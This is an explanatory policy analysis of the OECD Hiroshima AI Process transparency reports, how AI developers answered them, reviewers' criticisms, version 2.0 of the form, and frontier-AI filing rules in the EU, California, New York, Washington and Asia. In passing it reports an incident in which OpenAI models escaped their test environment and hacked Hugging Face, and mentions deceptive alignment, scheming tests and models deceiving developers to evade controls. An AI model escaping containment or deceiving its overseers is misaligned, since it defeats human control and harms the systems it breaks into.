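| Form of answer | One sentence with directions to its Transparency Hub | Several hundred words, including a long preamble | Several paragraphs and a list of risks |
| Severe risks it names | None in the report itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; advanced autonomy | Help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks, in a list that also covers privacy, bias and other risks |
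| Levels it describes | None in the report itself | Low, medium, high and critical | "High" and "Critical" |
| What the upper levels lead to | Not stated in the report itself | High or critical: more review and safeguards before deployment | High: sufficient safeguards before deployment. Critical: sufficient safeguards before further development |

Microsoft gives the fullest answer, although it begins with general remarks about AI governance, including a paragraph that appears twice in a row. It then explains three "tracked high-risk capabilities". The first is significantly helping someone who is trying to develop or use weapons. The second is significantly helping with highly disruptive hacking attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The third is advanced autonomy, which means completing expert-level tasks, including AI research, without help. Microsoft also commits to pausing development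 and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

OpenAI uses some of the same words differently. It treats "Critical" as a separate, more serious rating than "High", because a Critical rating affects whether the company can continue developing the model. In its answer, Microsoft treats high and critical ratings alike. Google calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". Some of these concern misuse, and others concern deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. A government that saw "critical" in all three filings could not assume that the companies meant the same level of danger.

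Anthropic publishes a system for classifying risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it mentions elsewhere in the report, but its answer on the subject is the hardest to use without leaving the report. It answered 36 of the 39 questions by referring readers to other pages, sometimes adding a sentence or two. The three exceptions were questions about whether it uses incident reports, how it trains staff and how it tells users that they are dealing with AI. It gave a link even when asked whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, which needs only a yes or no.

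Companies that already publish a lot have an understandable reason to link to existing documents instead of answering in full, because copying the material into another form takes time and the two versions can soon differ. But the OECD's template then works mainly as an index to the company's website, and anyone comparing developers has to piece together the answers from documents with different structures.

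Answers to the question about testing varied in a similar way. Anthropic again pointed to its hub. Microsoft said that a central red team, set up in 2018, tests products the company considers high-risk and is independent of the staff who build them. For other products, the development team generally does its own manual testing, and a review before launch covers the results.

OpenAI gave more detail about particular models. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who had access to several versions of the model over several months. Between them, the testers spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. OpenAI also named two independent evaluation organisations that had tested its o1 model. METR examined how well the model could work autonomously and carry out AI research, and Apollo Research tested it for scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims.

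Microsoft's answer is better for understanding how responsibility is divided within a company, while OpenAI's includes facts that an outsider could check with the organisations it names. The question allowed both approaches. Neither answer includes whether outsiders had tested Microsoft's newest model or how OpenAI keeps its testers independent of its product teams.

The companies were also fairly open about the limits of their tests, probably because the OECD had asked "with what caveats" they use risk measurements. Microsoft wrote that many widely used benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) translate poorly to real-world settings and lag behind what AI can do. OpenAI acknowledged that some harms are hard to quantify and that later changes to a model can make an earlier risk score unreliable. Asking directly about weaknesses seems to have worked better than generally inviting companies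 to describe good practice.

### What the 2026 reports add about agents

The OECD's most detailed early results from version 2.0 are about AI agents, which 26 of the 31 organisations in the main 2026 round build or deploy. Some have only a few agents for internal research, while at the other end of the range, agent features span thousands of product releases. The agents' uses include customer service, legal research, health care and online marketplaces.

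The OECD looked at how these 26 organisations assess the risks:

| What the organisation describes | Organisations, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 |
| How it covers agents when managing risks throughout a system's life | 16 |
| Risk assessments of the whole system as well as the model | 8 |

The last figure is the most worrying, because an agent's risks depend heavily on what it can access. A model that gives a wrong answer in a chat window may do little damage, but the same model could delete records or send money if a company connects it to the right tools. The eight organisations consider the data, memory, tools and other systems available to an agent, as well as its intended task. Their methods include reviewing how a system's parts fit together and working out how an attacker might exploit them.

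A company does not need a large safety department to assess what its AI products can do. One micro-enterprise told the OECD that it checks which tools each product can reach and "what it could do without human action".

The counts may not match what organisations actually do, because one may assess whole systems without saying so in its report and another may describe a practice it rarely follows. The counts also give a tiny consultancy the same weight as Google. A government could not tell from the totals alone whether the eight include the frontier developers, whose models many of the other organisations' agents probably use.

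## Can the reports be compared and believed?

Two outside teams reviewed the first round of HAIP reports, and both found large differences in how organisations had answered the same questions. The reports vary in length, scope and intended reader, and many of their claims are too general for an outsider to check. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire makes the reports somewhat easier to compare, but does much less to help anyone outside the reporting organisation verify that a report is true.

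### How the two teams worked

The first team, from three Japanese universities, interviewed the people who had written the reports. Its paper, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), covers 11 of the first 19 organisations to report: seven Japanese companies, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The video interviews took place in April and May 2025 and lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Interviewees spoke anonymously and for themselves, not for their employers. On 3 June, most of them attended a meeting at the University of Tokyo with Japanese officials, academics and members of Japan's AI Safety Institute.

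The team wrote to the other eight organisations but could not arrange interviews in time, so it interviewed every Japanese company that had reported but no organisation with fewer than 250 employees. Anthropic was also missing at first, but it was on the list of interviewees by July, when Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi presented the findings (*Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2025) at a side event to a meeting of national AI safety institutes in Vancouver.

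All the interviewees worked for companies that had chosen to report, so the study can't explain why other companies didn't. The setting was also friendly to the Hiroshima process. Ema lists an affiliation with Japan's AI Safety Institute, and the official who opened the Tokyo meeting had been a driving force behind the process.

The second team, Bogen and colleagues, came from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and held interviews. They deliberately included people who knew little about the framework, and organisations that knew it well but had not reported.

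The survey is the weakest part of the study. It used a convenience sample, meaning whoever was easiest to reach, recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail, and that figure can't be generalized to the AI industry or the public.

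The paper also combines the survey, the interviews and a reading of the reports into one set of findings, without stating how many interviews were held. Readers often can't tell which source a finding comes from. The counts based on the reports are more reliable because anyone can repeat them using the same 24 documents, although sorting reports by scope takes some judgement.

Some of the companies under review have ties to the study. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all reported, are general donors to Brookings. One author, Joshua Meltzer, worked on the study at Brookings and had moved to a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. The authors state that no donation influenced their conclusions, and they criticize the large developers fairly sharply. But they describe those developers' habits without naming the companies, while they name TELUS Digital and a tiny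 German consultancy when discussing questions that did not fit.

### Why the answers are hard to set side by side

The 24 reports run from 9 to 60 pages, and half have 17 pages or fewer. Length is a poor guide to content. By Bogen and colleagues' page counts, the second-longest report, at 43 pages, is from TELUS Digital, which marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

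Differences in scope are a bigger obstacle to comparison. Some organisations reported on the whole company and others on specific models. They also answered in different roles, with eight responding as developers, six as deployers, and the other ten as a mix of the two or something else. Even good answers on testing, like those from Microsoft and OpenAI, may therefore not show which company tests more thoroughly.

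The kind of business also affected what organisations wrote. Bogen and colleagues found that telecoms and IT services companies mostly described their existing corporate risk management systems and wrote little about the dangers of frontier models. Many small developers wrote in detail about testing but said little about who makes decisions. Some mixed useful content with advertising for their expertise.

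About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links. Some used them to add detail to an answer, and others used them to replace it, as Anthropic did for most of the form. In about a third of reports, organisations referred back to an earlier answer. OpenAI replied to a question about independent experts by pointing to its answer on testing. It began its answer on how it deals with risks across a system's life by referring the reader to "section 1 and 2 of this report", although the question is in section 2.

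The largest companies included the most links. Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies facing intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail on the form than much smaller ones, despite having the staff to answer fully.

The Tokyo interviews help explain this variety. Ema and colleagues found that companies were writing for five audiences: international bodies, governments, business customers, the general public and their own employees. A company that sells to other businesses may write for a client's engineers and compliance officers, while a consumer brand looks for examples that anyone can follow. Several interviewees did not know how much detail to give. The team also noticed that organisations used common words such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency" in different senses.

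Ema and colleagues proposed that each organisation state its intended audience at the start of its report. They did not want the OECD to write a separate form for each audience. Stating the audience would help readers interpret the answers, but it would not make an answer meant for engineers easier to compare with one meant for shoppers.

### The case for a flexible form

There are good reasons to leave organisations some freedom. A school, a telecoms operator and a frontier developer can't all give useful answers to a narrow set of technical questions, and making them try would produce a lot of irrelevant text. Some interviewees in Tokyo also found the vague term "advanced AI systems" useful because it let them report on newer or smaller technologies, such as compact language models and AI agents, that a stricter definition might have excluded.

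However, an open form also takes effort to complete. People told Bogen and colleagues that having to decide what to include and how to present it could deter companies that might otherwise report. Small companies have the fewest staff to spare for this. Past a certain point, more flexibility may therefore reduce participation.

Both teams sought a compromise. Ema and colleagues wanted shared definitions and more guidance, and have since provided some of that guidance in *HAIP Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2026), a practical guide for organisations with a worksheet. Bogen and colleagues recommended a mix of structured and open questions, with a stable core and other parts that the OECD could update. They also suggested publishing short examples of good answers and setting minimum expectations for some questions.

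### What an outsider can check

Bogen and colleagues found few claims in the reports that were specific enough for a reader to test. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other results. Most also did not distinguish their existing practices from those they were planning or trying out.

OpenAI's 2025 report has examples of both problems, even though it is one of the more detailed ones. OpenAI lists the kinds of measurement it uses, including how often it flags a model's outputs and how performance differs between demographic groups, but gives no values for any of them. Elsewhere it writes that significant test findings "can be fed back into model update cycles". That is probably true, but OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens or whether anyone has to do it. On secure testing, OpenAI says it tests in places that "meet high security standards",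 but it sets those standards itself.

The wording of version 1 was partly responsible. Bogen and colleagues point out that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could truthfully answer with a general yes. On privacy, for instance, organisations tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining how they removed personal details from training data.

The form also does not ask companies which incidents occurred. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its own monitor of AI incidents, describes a serious case from July 2026. During internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer could answer every question on the form accurately without mentioning a break-in of this kind.

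The OECD does not verify reports, so others would have to. Ema and colleagues divide the work into three parts. AI safety institutes, the OECD and the UN would advise companies on writing accurate reports. Government agencies and courts would act against unfair or deceptive practices. Journalists, academics, civil society groups and the market would detect and deter false claims.

This is a sensible division, but the second and third parts depend on the reports containing specific claims. A court could examine a false claim that outside experts had tested a model for three months, but it would struggle with a claim that the company takes testing seriously.

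Independent audits would give readers more to rely on. Ema and colleagues thought audits might work better outside the Hiroshima framework, so that the framework could remain a voluntary exercise in openness. Bogen and colleagues recommended that organisations disclose whether anyone had audited parts of their report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. These positions are compatible, because an organisation could commission an audit separately and record the result in its report, and the OECD would not have to inspect anybody.

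### Should anyone rank the reports?

The Tokyo team started this dispute at the June 2025 meeting by presenting a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking, to which some participants objected strongly. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to report what was said but not who said it, so Ema and colleagues do not identify the objectors. They also do not say how many there were. By July, the team was describing the purpose of the reports as promoting transparency and "Not Scoring".

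The objectors argued that a standard score might punish a company for leaving blank a question irrelevant to its business, and that companies might start writing to please the scorers. They also argued, as participants also told the OECD, that a ranking could penalise honesty and deter companies from reporting. In an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the Tokyo team proposed treating a report as "a credit for choosing openness".

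A company that admits to gaps in its testing gets the same listing as one that fills its pages with generalities, so it gains nothing extra by being candid. Bogen and colleagues argue that reports become more valuable when readers can distinguish the best performers from those with a lot of room to improve. If readers can't do this, a company with strong practices has less reason to take part. Bogen and colleagues also note that some companies may resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses.

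Both arguments are predictions about how companies would behave, and neither team could test them. The objectors have an interest in the outcome, but they would also be the ones deciding whether to leave, so their warning deserves some weight.

Outsiders already grade the same companies. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, grades them in six areas. Anthropic came first overall, and OpenAI led on risk assessment. The index also covers companies that have never published a HAIP report. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI received failing grades.

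A company can be graded even if it stays out of the OECD's scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI reported again in 2026 despite outside grading, which suggests that they can tolerate it. A ranking based on the HAIP reports might still discourage reporting more, because a company could avoid it by not reporting.

Readers can compare reports without ranking the companies. Bogen and colleagues suggested that the OECD let readers filter reports by type of organisation, size and topic. A hospital choosing a supplier could then compare how similar companies handle privacy. Filtering would also answer much of the objection raised in Tokyo, where many companies, according to Ema and colleagues, opposed rankings made "without considering business model differences". Those differences are large between RATP and Google but much smaller among the few companies that train frontier models, so the objection is weakest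 for the group that matters most to governments.

Better comparisons could reward companies as well as embarrass them. Bogen and colleagues want governments and large customers to consider giving credit for meaningful reports when they award contracts or funding. One interviewee in Tokyo thought that interest from shareholders and institutional investors could be a strong incentive. Buyers and investors would need reports that help them choose between companies, because a logo given to every participant doesn't show how they differ.

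### Which complaints version 2.0 meets

The OECD released version 2.0 four months after Bogen and colleagues published their study. Several of the changes match requests from reviewers and participants, but the OECD left other complaints largely unaddressed.

| Complaint about version 1 | What version 2.0 contains | Does it meet the complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear whether to answer as a developer or a deployer | Boxes for an organisation's roles, and symbols showing which questions suit each role | Largely |
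| Questions that invite a bare "yes" | Follow-ups to most of them, asking for a description | Largely |
| Answers too varied to compare | Tick-boxes on most topics, along with text boxes | Partly |
| Common terms used in different senses | Definitions of some terms, including red-teaming and AI agents | Partly |
| Plans mixed with current practice | A way to separate them in the questions on agents and on telling users about AI, but hardly anywhere else | Barely |
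| Unclear whether to describe the company or its models | One set of answers for the whole organisation | No |
| Links in place of answers | Several requests for links, with no instruction to summarise the linked pages | No |
| Few results or figures | Fields for naming tools and metrics, but not for the results | No |
| No information on audits of the answers | Boxes for outside testing of AI systems, but not for audits of the report | No |
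| No stated audience | No field for one | No |

The improvements mostly concern how organisations describe their procedures. A government could now count how many developers tick "independent third-party red teaming", which would have taken hours of reading under version 1. It still couldn't tell from the tick how long the testers had or what they found.

Figures are the most obvious omission, because even companies see the need for them. Microsoft worked on version 2.0 through an informal OECD-led task force. It has described the lack of consistent measurement as a major gap in the industry, IT Brief Australia reported, because nobody can assess progress if each organisation measures it differently. The names that companies enter in the new form's metrics fields would at least show whether they are measuring the same things.

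Companies have helped shape the questions from the beginning. Ema and colleagues list 17 organisations that contributed to version 1, most of them companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the time of the Brookings study, fewer than half of the 17 had submitted a report, and Meta and Mistral AI were among those that had not. It makes sense to consult developers because they know which questions they can answer, but they also have a reason to prefer questions about process to questions about results.

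The OECD could help readers straight away by adding the search filters that Bogen and colleagues recommended. Its public online list can be searched only by keyword, country and reporting period. Organisations now state their roles on the form and can add their size, so the filters would require no new questions.

Bogen and colleagues also proposed seven points that a good answer on risk might cover. Version 2.0 covers three of them fairly directly: who has the authority to decide, at which stage of a system's life each check happens, and whether the board is involved. It has no question on whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure, or on measures that go beyond what the law requires. It only touches on the other two points, which are how a company sets priorities among risks and which kinds of harm its rules address.

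### Which risks, and which safeguards?

More recently, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), from the MIT research group FutureTech, criticised that gap in *Unmitigated?*. They credit version 2.0 with more structured questions and better tailoring to different roles, but object that the OECD still does not ask organisations which AI risks they are exposed to, or which safeguard addresses which risk. They argue that a company could describe its whole process for managing risk without naming a single risk that it faces.

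The objection comes from a much larger study of disclosures by the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including any HAIP reports they could find. They used a language model to search them for references to 24 types of AI risk, and people checked the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% did not publicly acknowledge any of the 24 risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% did not, plus or minus about eight percentage points.

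Companies that did mention risks tended to choose familiar ones. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that people did not intend. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one safeguard, but they rarely connected it with a particular risk.

These figures can't show how well version 2.0 works, because the team collected most of its documents in January and February 2026, before the new form existed. Its criticism of the form comes from reading the questions. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was a listed company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, and some of the research group's other funders were among the companies studied. The team says the bank had no influence on the data or findings, and the other funders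 had none on any part of the study.

The form shows that the criticism of its questions is mostly right. Question 1 lets an organisation tick that it has an internal list of risks, but the OECD does not ask to see the list. A company with a capability threshold for only one danger, such as hacking, can tick the same box as a company that also has thresholds for weapons and autonomy.

Question 1A, on thresholds for severe risks, comes closest to what the MIT team wants. Organisations "may also describe" situations in which their systems could pose an unreasonable or intolerable risk, but they don't have to.

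Question 7, the main question on managing risk, has a table for safeguards, but its rows are the stages of a system's life, from planning to operation. An organisation might write "red-teaming" in the row for checking a model before release. A reader would know when the testing happens, but not whether it covers biological weapons, racial bias or leaks of private data.

Saeri and colleagues overstate the problem slightly. In several places the OECD names a risk and asks what the organisation does about it. It includes separate questions on privacy, copyright, cybersecurity and insider threats, and another on controls for AI agents. A completed report will therefore connect some safeguards with some risks. The link is missing mainly for the severe dangers of frontier models, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes human control, where a government would probably want it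 most.

A better question could use a table with one row for each risk. The organisation would mark whether the risk applies to it, name the safeguards and, ideally, give some evidence that they work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is a precedent. Saeri and colleagues point out that an organisation following it must list every control in the standard and justify including or excluding each one.

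The researchers propose that all large companies report on a small common set of risks, and on others that depend on their industry and their role in AI. They also argue that naming a risk need not help an attacker, because a company can acknowledge that its AI systems have security weaknesses without explaining how to exploit them.

Such a table would be short enough for a small company to complete and specific enough to let readers compare reports. It would also make the reports much easier to score, so the companies that objected in Tokyo might well object again.

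## What do frontier developers already have to file with governments?

A developer that sells a frontier model in Europe and the United States must give governments some of the specific facts that most HAIP reports lack, such as test results and incident details. The European Union has the most detailed rules, which have applied since August 2025. California's rules took effect in January 2026, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government examines some models before release under an arrangement it calls voluntary.

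### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers all general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers deal mainly with the European Commission's AI Office.

| Filing | Trigger | Main contents | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A model reaches the threshold, or the developer learns that it will | Information showing that the model meets the threshold | Within two weeks | The Commission, which must publish a list of these models |
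| Technical documentation | Release of a general-purpose model in the EU | Name, version, release date, design, training data, computing power, energy use | Ready at release, but sent only on request | The AI Office and national authorities; companies building on the model see part of it |
| Safety and Security Framework | Having a model with systemic risk | How the company assesses and limits severe risks, and who is responsible | Complete within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
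| Model Report | Release of a model with systemic risk | Risks, test results, safeguards and reasons for release | By release, with later updates | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Serious-incident report | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model's role, the response | First report within 2 to 15 days | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

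The first filing is the notification. Under the law's current text, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two-week period can start as soon as it becomes known that a model will meet the threshold. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that this may be before training is complete. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, this is because a large training run takes a lot of planning. A company that has set aside the chips can estimate in advance how much computing power it will use.

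A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties do not apply. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notification. It must keep a public list of all models with systemic risk, leaving out confidential business information. This list is the closest any of these laws comes to a public register of frontier models, but the article does not require it to include how or when developers trained the models.

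The technical documentation looks more like a registry entry. Developers can prepare it with a standard form that comes with the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. (This is separate from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct.) artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the form's fields, which include a model's name, version, release date and size, and the computing power and energy used to produce it.

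However, the developer keeps the completed form until the AI Office requests it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and can cover only strictly necessary items, according to the Code's text as reproduced on an unofficial website (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). The EU therefore has a form with many of the right fields but no routine way of collecting it.

### The Model Report

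The most demanding EU document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which signatories of the Code write for each model with systemic risk. It must contain:

- a description of the model, its training, its versions and how the developer intends it to behave, including the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything);
- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
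- all test results that help explain the systemic risks, how the developer ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and their limitations, including protection against theft of the model;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part;
- a broad account of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months;
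- anything about the model that changes the wider risks, such as a new technique that makes training much more efficient.

The requirement to provide random samples is particularly good because companies choose how to summarise their tests, and officials who can read a model's actual outputs have some chance of spotting a misleading summary. The AI Office can also ask for more samples.

Developers must give the AI Office access to the report by the time they release the model, and they may redact only what national security law requires them to. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with the justification for release. Officials may therefore receive the test results three weeks after the model's public release.

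Developers must update the report if something seriously undermines their case for release, such as a new capability or an incident. They also send an update for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Each update has a version number, a date and a list of changes, all of which would be useful in a registry.

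The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither the Code nor a later European standard has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most relevant developers have signed the Code. The others may send similar information in a different structure, so even the EU cannot count on receiving a Model Report from every developer.

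### Serious incidents and EU enforcement

The Act itself only requires developers to report relevant information about incidents "without undue delay", but the Code sets deadlines according to the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

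The first report covers the basic facts, and a root cause analysis can follow. The developer then provides an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports with fields based on the Code, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes.

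These duties do not guarantee that officials hear about an incident from the developer first. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes the reaction after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

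The Commission's main enforcement powers took effect weeks later, on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules and giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or have the developer withdraw it.

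The European Commission can also inspect models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand access to source code, model weights and the systems that host a model, including access beyond what the company's own employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot see how officials test its model. In urgent cases, it can block a release before opening formal proceedings.

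The Commission has so far described technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. But it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

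Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with the EU AI Act, so the EU may have little documentation on older models. The EU also postponed several parts of the Act in July 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines* explains that these extensions apply to high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers particular uses of AI.

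### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

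| Filing | Trigger | Main contents | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: frontier AI framework | Being a large developer | How the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, secures its models and responds to incidents | Reviewed yearly; significant changes published within 30 days | Public |
| California: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of risk assessments and outside testing | By release | Public |
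| California: internal-use summary | A large developer's assessment of risks from using its own frontier models | A summary of the assessment | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| California: incident report | A critical safety incident | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, any link to internal use | Within 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence; an appropriate authority in urgent cases |
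| New York, from 2027 | Being a frontier developer, with most duties on large ones; safety incidents | Company disclosures, risk management documents, incident reports | 72 hours for incidents | The Department of Financial Services; risk documents are public |
| US federal pre-release access | A developer's agreement to take part | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | The federal government |

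The internal-use summary is the most unusual of these. AI companies often use a new model themselves before selling it, for example to write code or do research. A dangerous model could therefore cause harm without reaching the public, and a law that applied only at release would not cover that harm.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's SB 53 than it does now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to revise it, and signed the revisions on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the revised act closely tracks SB 53 but diverges in a few important ways. Developers will have to file disclosures in addition to the risk plans and incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

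New York's requirements may also grow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make and enforce rules. A common format based only on the Act's wording could soon be out of date.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. New York will have the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. By comparison, a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million.

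### Washington's role

In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would have access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order sets no fine for refusing, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that it disclaims any licensing requirement.

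But developers have reason not to treat it as purely voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Little is public about what developers have to provide. In early November the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether developers complete a standard form or whether officials keep records that another government could use.

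The federal government may also eliminate the state filing requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order from 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order does not itself repeal those laws.

Congress could override the state laws that require these filings. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would override state laws for three years. A Senate draft would also override them, place a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither draft appears to have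 become law by early December 2026, so California's filings are still due and New York's should begin on schedule.

SB 53 lets California's emergency office recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. Developers can then comply by following the federal standards instead. This is a useful model for a common format because a government can keep its own legal reporting requirement while accepting a form designed elsewhere. However, the provision covers only federal rules and only incident reports.

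### Asia

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to manage safety risks and send the results to the science ministry. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes no comparable filing duty or fines and relies on companies to cooperate with the government. China requires providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch.

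### Connecting the filings to a model

A registry of models would have to link each filing to the right entry, which is difficult because not all filings are about models. The EU notification, the Model Report and California's transparency report cover particular models, but the frameworks cover companies. Incident reports cover events and may involve a model that the developer has since replaced.

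Even the term "model" has no fixed meaning. Under the EU Code, one model can include many versions with different training, tools or safeguards, and one Model Report can cover several models if readers need to understand those models together. California requires a new transparency report for each "substantially modified" version. One EU Model Report could therefore correspond to three or four California reports, with no shared reference number to connect them.

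Incident reports are also a problem because the EU report has to identify the model involved, but the model's name is not among the four items that California requires. An official could probably work out the model from the description, but a computer matching thousands of records might not be able to, so a compulsory model identifier would be an easy improvement.

The EU and California also require reports of different events. A serious cyberattack by a model is reportable under the EU Code even if nobody is hurt. In California, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore probably be reportable under the EU Code but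 might not be in California. A registry that only added up the reports would make the same model look more dangerous in one jurisdiction than in the other.

### When governments find out

Of the filings in the EU and the two states, only the EU notification is designed to reach a government before training ends. A registry of training runs in progress would therefore depend heavily on that notification, a short document that only has to show that a model will cross a threshold. Federal officials may see a model before the public does, but only after its main training run is over.

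Developers file most of the detailed information when they release a model. If a company never releases a model in the EU, its Model Report for that model never comes due. California's internal-use summaries could partly fill this gap, but they cover risk assessments and need not include a training run's computing power or dates.

Release dates can also differ between countries. A developer might launch a model in the United States in March and in Europe in June, after further training and with different safeguards. The filings in both places would be accurate but would describe slightly different systems. A common format would need separate fields for the end of training, the first internal use and the release in each jurisdiction.

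### Public and confidential information

Governments generally keep the most specific information confidential. California does not publish individual incident reports, but from 2027 its emergency office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. EU officials must protect trade secrets in the documents they collect. Under the Code, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material first.

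To cover all of this, a workable format would need a public part, perhaps with a model's name, developer and release date, and a restricted part for test results, security measures and incidents. The EU's documentation form already marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The same approach could work internationally if governments agreed on who may see each part.

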